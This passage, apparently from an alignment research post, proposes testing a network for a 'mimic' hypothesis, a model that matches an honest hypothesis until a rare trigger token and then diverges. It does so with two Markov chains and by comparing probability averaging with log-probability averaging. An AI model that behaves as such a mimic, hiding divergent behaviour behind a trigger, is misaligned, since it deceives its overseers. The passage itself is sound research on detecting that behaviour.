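The proposed steering test, which uses two Markov chains that differ sharply only after a rare token, could also serve as a harmless test of a mimic. After that token, one chain would make the same predictions as the honest hypothesis in the example above, and the other would make the same predictions as the mimic. The experimenter would set the network's internal weight on the mimic chain to 0.1. The network would then give the mimic's token a probability of about 0.1 if it averages probabilities, or 0.003 if it averages log-probabilities.
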